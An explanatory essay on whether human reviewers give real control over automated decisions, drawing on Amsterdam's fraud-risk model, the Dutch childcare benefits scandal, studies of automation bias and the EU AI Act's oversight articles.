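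No one could have learned this in advance by reading the curves. A curve shows how assets affect the risk score, but the share of women wrongly flagged also depends on how much women typically own and how often their applications turn out to be in order, and neither fact is in the model. The training data also came from past investigations, with whatever prejudices the investigators had, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

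Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the excess of flags by raising the threshold, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of the bias may be due to chance. If half the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, a 22% gap would be only about 22 people. The pilot's manager wanted another year of testing, which might have settled the matter but would have meant investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

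The readable design helped in other ways. Journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score each detail, and the city could have told anyone it flagged which of the 15 variables had raised their score. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, presents this transparency as a benefit. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process.

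After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers pick out suspicious applications. The city's analysis had found that the caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

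## Does a human reviewer restore control over automated decisions?

Amsterdam gave up its model and went back to caseworkers, but many organisations keep the model and have a person check its decisions. How much control that person has depends on their working conditions. For example, a lender's model might refuse an applicant because a clerk typed her income as €4,000 instead of €40,000. A reviewer can catch this only if the screen shows the income as well as the score, and if there is time to compare it with her payslips. The reviewer also needs the authority to approve the loan, and a manager who won't hold the delay against them. Reviewers also need to hear about past mistakes, which is often the hardest condition to meet because a lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

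The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, involved a learned model and human reviewers who lacked most of this.

### How the Dutch model picked people to check

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency used a "risk classification model" on applications for rent and childcare benefits. The junior finance minister described the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff proposed indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance from home to the childcare centre. They gave the model thousands of applications that people had already judged correct or incorrect, and the model calculated how strongly each indicator was linked to mistakes.

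Every month, the model gave each pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, and the agency held back the new or increased payment until they had finished. The review results became new training examples, which changed the indicators' weights. This is why Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model self-learning.

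One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Lacking it raised the score, but never enough to trigger a review by itself. The agency dropped this indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. In a second letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff had reviewed.

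### What the reviewers could and couldn't see

Amnesty International found that the agency gave reviewers no information about why the model had flagged an application. The first letter to parliament confirms this and adds that the reviewers didn't know the score either.

Hiding the score has one advantage, since a reviewer who sees 0.98 may keep looking until they find a mistake. But it also kept reviewers from noticing when a flag was based on wrong data or on someone's citizenship. Their job was to check whether the application met the legal requirements, not to check the model.

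Reviewers didn't find fault with every application the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, found that the model selected almost 93,000 applications and that 60–70% of them ended with a lower benefit or none. Some of these cuts were wrong, because reviewers also cut benefits when applicants hadn't sent documents or the agency hadn't recorded them properly. In a sample of 600 selected childcare applications, the agency asked for documents in 448 cases and got no reply or an incomplete one in 221. It sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases.

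A wrong cut could also add an error to the model's training data, because the application would be labeled incorrect unless somebody fixed the record. The 93,000 applications led to only about 3,700 objections, or 4%. In the childcare sample, the agency accepted 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision. The sample wasn't representative of all cases, but it suggests that people who complained were often right. The agency also had staff review some randomly chosen applications, which was useful because it would otherwise have learned nothing about mistakes among applications with low scores.

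No reviewer could have discovered the over-representation from individual files, because finding it required comparing the people selected with everyone who received benefits. The agency regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results, but according to the first letter, it didn't reflect enough on the output as a whole. It first did so properly in late 2019 and didn't use the model again.

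### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model determined whom the agency checked, but how much parents had to repay after a mistake depended on how officials and judges applied the law. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes an "all or nothing" approach. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if they had acted in good faith. The agency could reclaim benefits going back five years. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019, and the law had no workable exception for hardship until 2020.

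Suppose the agency checks 100 families who each received €10,000 and each can't account for €200. Under the "all or nothing" rule, they must repay all €1 million. A fairer model would spread the repayments differently but leave the total unchanged. A law that reclaimed only the €200 from each family would reduce the total to €20,000, though a biased model would still make poorer and non-Dutch families pay too much of it.

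Some of the worst treatment came from rules that anyone at the agency could read. Between 2012 and 2019, the agency labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence, and 94% of these labels were unjustified. Amnesty International reports that the agency applied the label automatically to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, and that people given this label couldn't repay in instalments. It also says that the agency had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

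The agency's 2024 study compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had reviewed for other reasons. It found no sign that reviewers treated the first group more harshly. However, the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, and the study deliberately did not test whether the model had picked the right people. The results are fair evidence that the harshness had other causes, but they don't justify the unequal selection.

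When the agency compared its lists, it found that about 5,500 of the people the model had selected for review were recognised victims of the scandal. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement, puts the total number of recognised victims at just over 43,000, so the model selected roughly 13% of them. The true share could be higher. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say the government wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If all 20,000 came off the total and none off the 5,500, the share would be 24%. The agency also passed the model's scores to teams investigating suspected fraud, so the model may have harmed people it never selected for review. Even so, it probably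 played a direct part in only a minority of cases.

### When reviewers can see the model's advice

Unlike the Dutch reviewers, most reviewers see what the system recommends, which exposes them to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a doctor accepting a program's mistaken diagnosis. In an error of omission, the doctor overlooks a tumour because the program didn't mark it.

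*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39). If the better of the two averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average about 77.7. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better.

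A reviewer can correct some of a model's mistakes and still lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. The reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes but overrules it in seven cases where it was right, so the total falls to 87. The reviewer may still be worth having if the four corrected mistakes would have made people lose their homes and the seven new ones are minor, but a count of correct answers doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so a reviewer would probably lower accuracy on more tasks now.

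Some newer studies examine why people miss mistakes. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The first result matters for any office where staff can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

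These experiments may exaggerate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks that matched their real work. When studies of this kind did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that participants in the other studies often had no incentive to check the AI properly. This is somewhat reassuring about experts, but less so about officials with long queues, who may also have little incentive to check.

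### Do explanations help the reviewer?

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explaining an AI's recommendations can make people rely on it more. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, a reviewer can check "Refused because income is €4,000" against a payslip, but "Refused because of a pattern across 40 variables" gives them nothing to check. Reasons based on Shapley values have the further weakness that they change with the comparison the lender chooses.

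*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to parole prisoners after seeing an AI recommendation. The cases, shown in random order, covered every combination of the factors the researchers varied, including the prisoner's race and sex and how biased the AI was. Participants made fairer decisions when they saw explanations that addressed fairness. This is encouraging because the Dutch reviewers had no such information. But the participants knew they were in a study and had no backlog of real cases.

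The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. High agreement shows a problem only when it includes cases where the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in eight cases out of ten, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 80% of the time, while someone who copies every answer agrees 100% of the time.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But they then have to work through every case themselves, which the organisation may have bought the system to avoid. After two studies with human judges, *Confirmation bias* (2025) concluded that helping people assess an AI that is usually right seems to be difficult in general.

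### Can a reviewer make a flawed system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 40 policies that require it. He argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person who approved the decision. In Hindi's *Green* (2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases to review in little time.

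European data protection law gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer changes nothing, because the right to an explanation is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Courts can disregard a purely formal review, but only if someone brings a case. Dutch ministers likewise stressed that the model never decided anyone's benefit automatically, which was true but did little to help the people the model selected.

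The usual reply is that oversight works if organisations meet certain conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several. Reviewers must know that they are allowed to overrule the system, and their training must include cases it is known to get wrong. Overruling must not hurt their careers, for example by lowering the number of cases they complete. When they decide, they need to see the system's confidence level, what drove its output and its limits.

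These conditions are reasonable, and the weaker automation bias among experts doing realistic work gives them some support. But a written policy doesn't show whether an organisation meets them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well the oversight works. A checklist would show that a reviewer had attended a training course. An experiment could add 50 cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's normal work, and a reviewer who caught 15 of them would be missing 70%.

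An organisation would have to repeat such tests, because people's behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually moved back towards their old habits.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting one. The public would also have a say. Green's proposal fits the Dutch case better than improving the reviewers' working conditions would. With more time and information, the reviewers might have caught lost documents and unfair flags, but they would still have been enforcing the "all or nothing" rule. The proposal also allows people to control a system through its overall results, as Google does when its raters judge a change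 before release.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The company that supplies a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

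- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the law requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately, but it allows exceptions for police and border control.

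Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, these rules cover the information and authority that a reviewer needs. They don't mention time, unless "support" includes it, and neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that suppliers must make awareness of automation bias possible, and that the law divides responsibility for countering it unevenly between suppliers and users. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because the 2,784 people who labelled data corrected less when correcting took more effort, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't have reduced that effort.

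None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. FEDIL's *AI Act update* reports that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for certain systems, so some benefits agencies may not have to comply until then.
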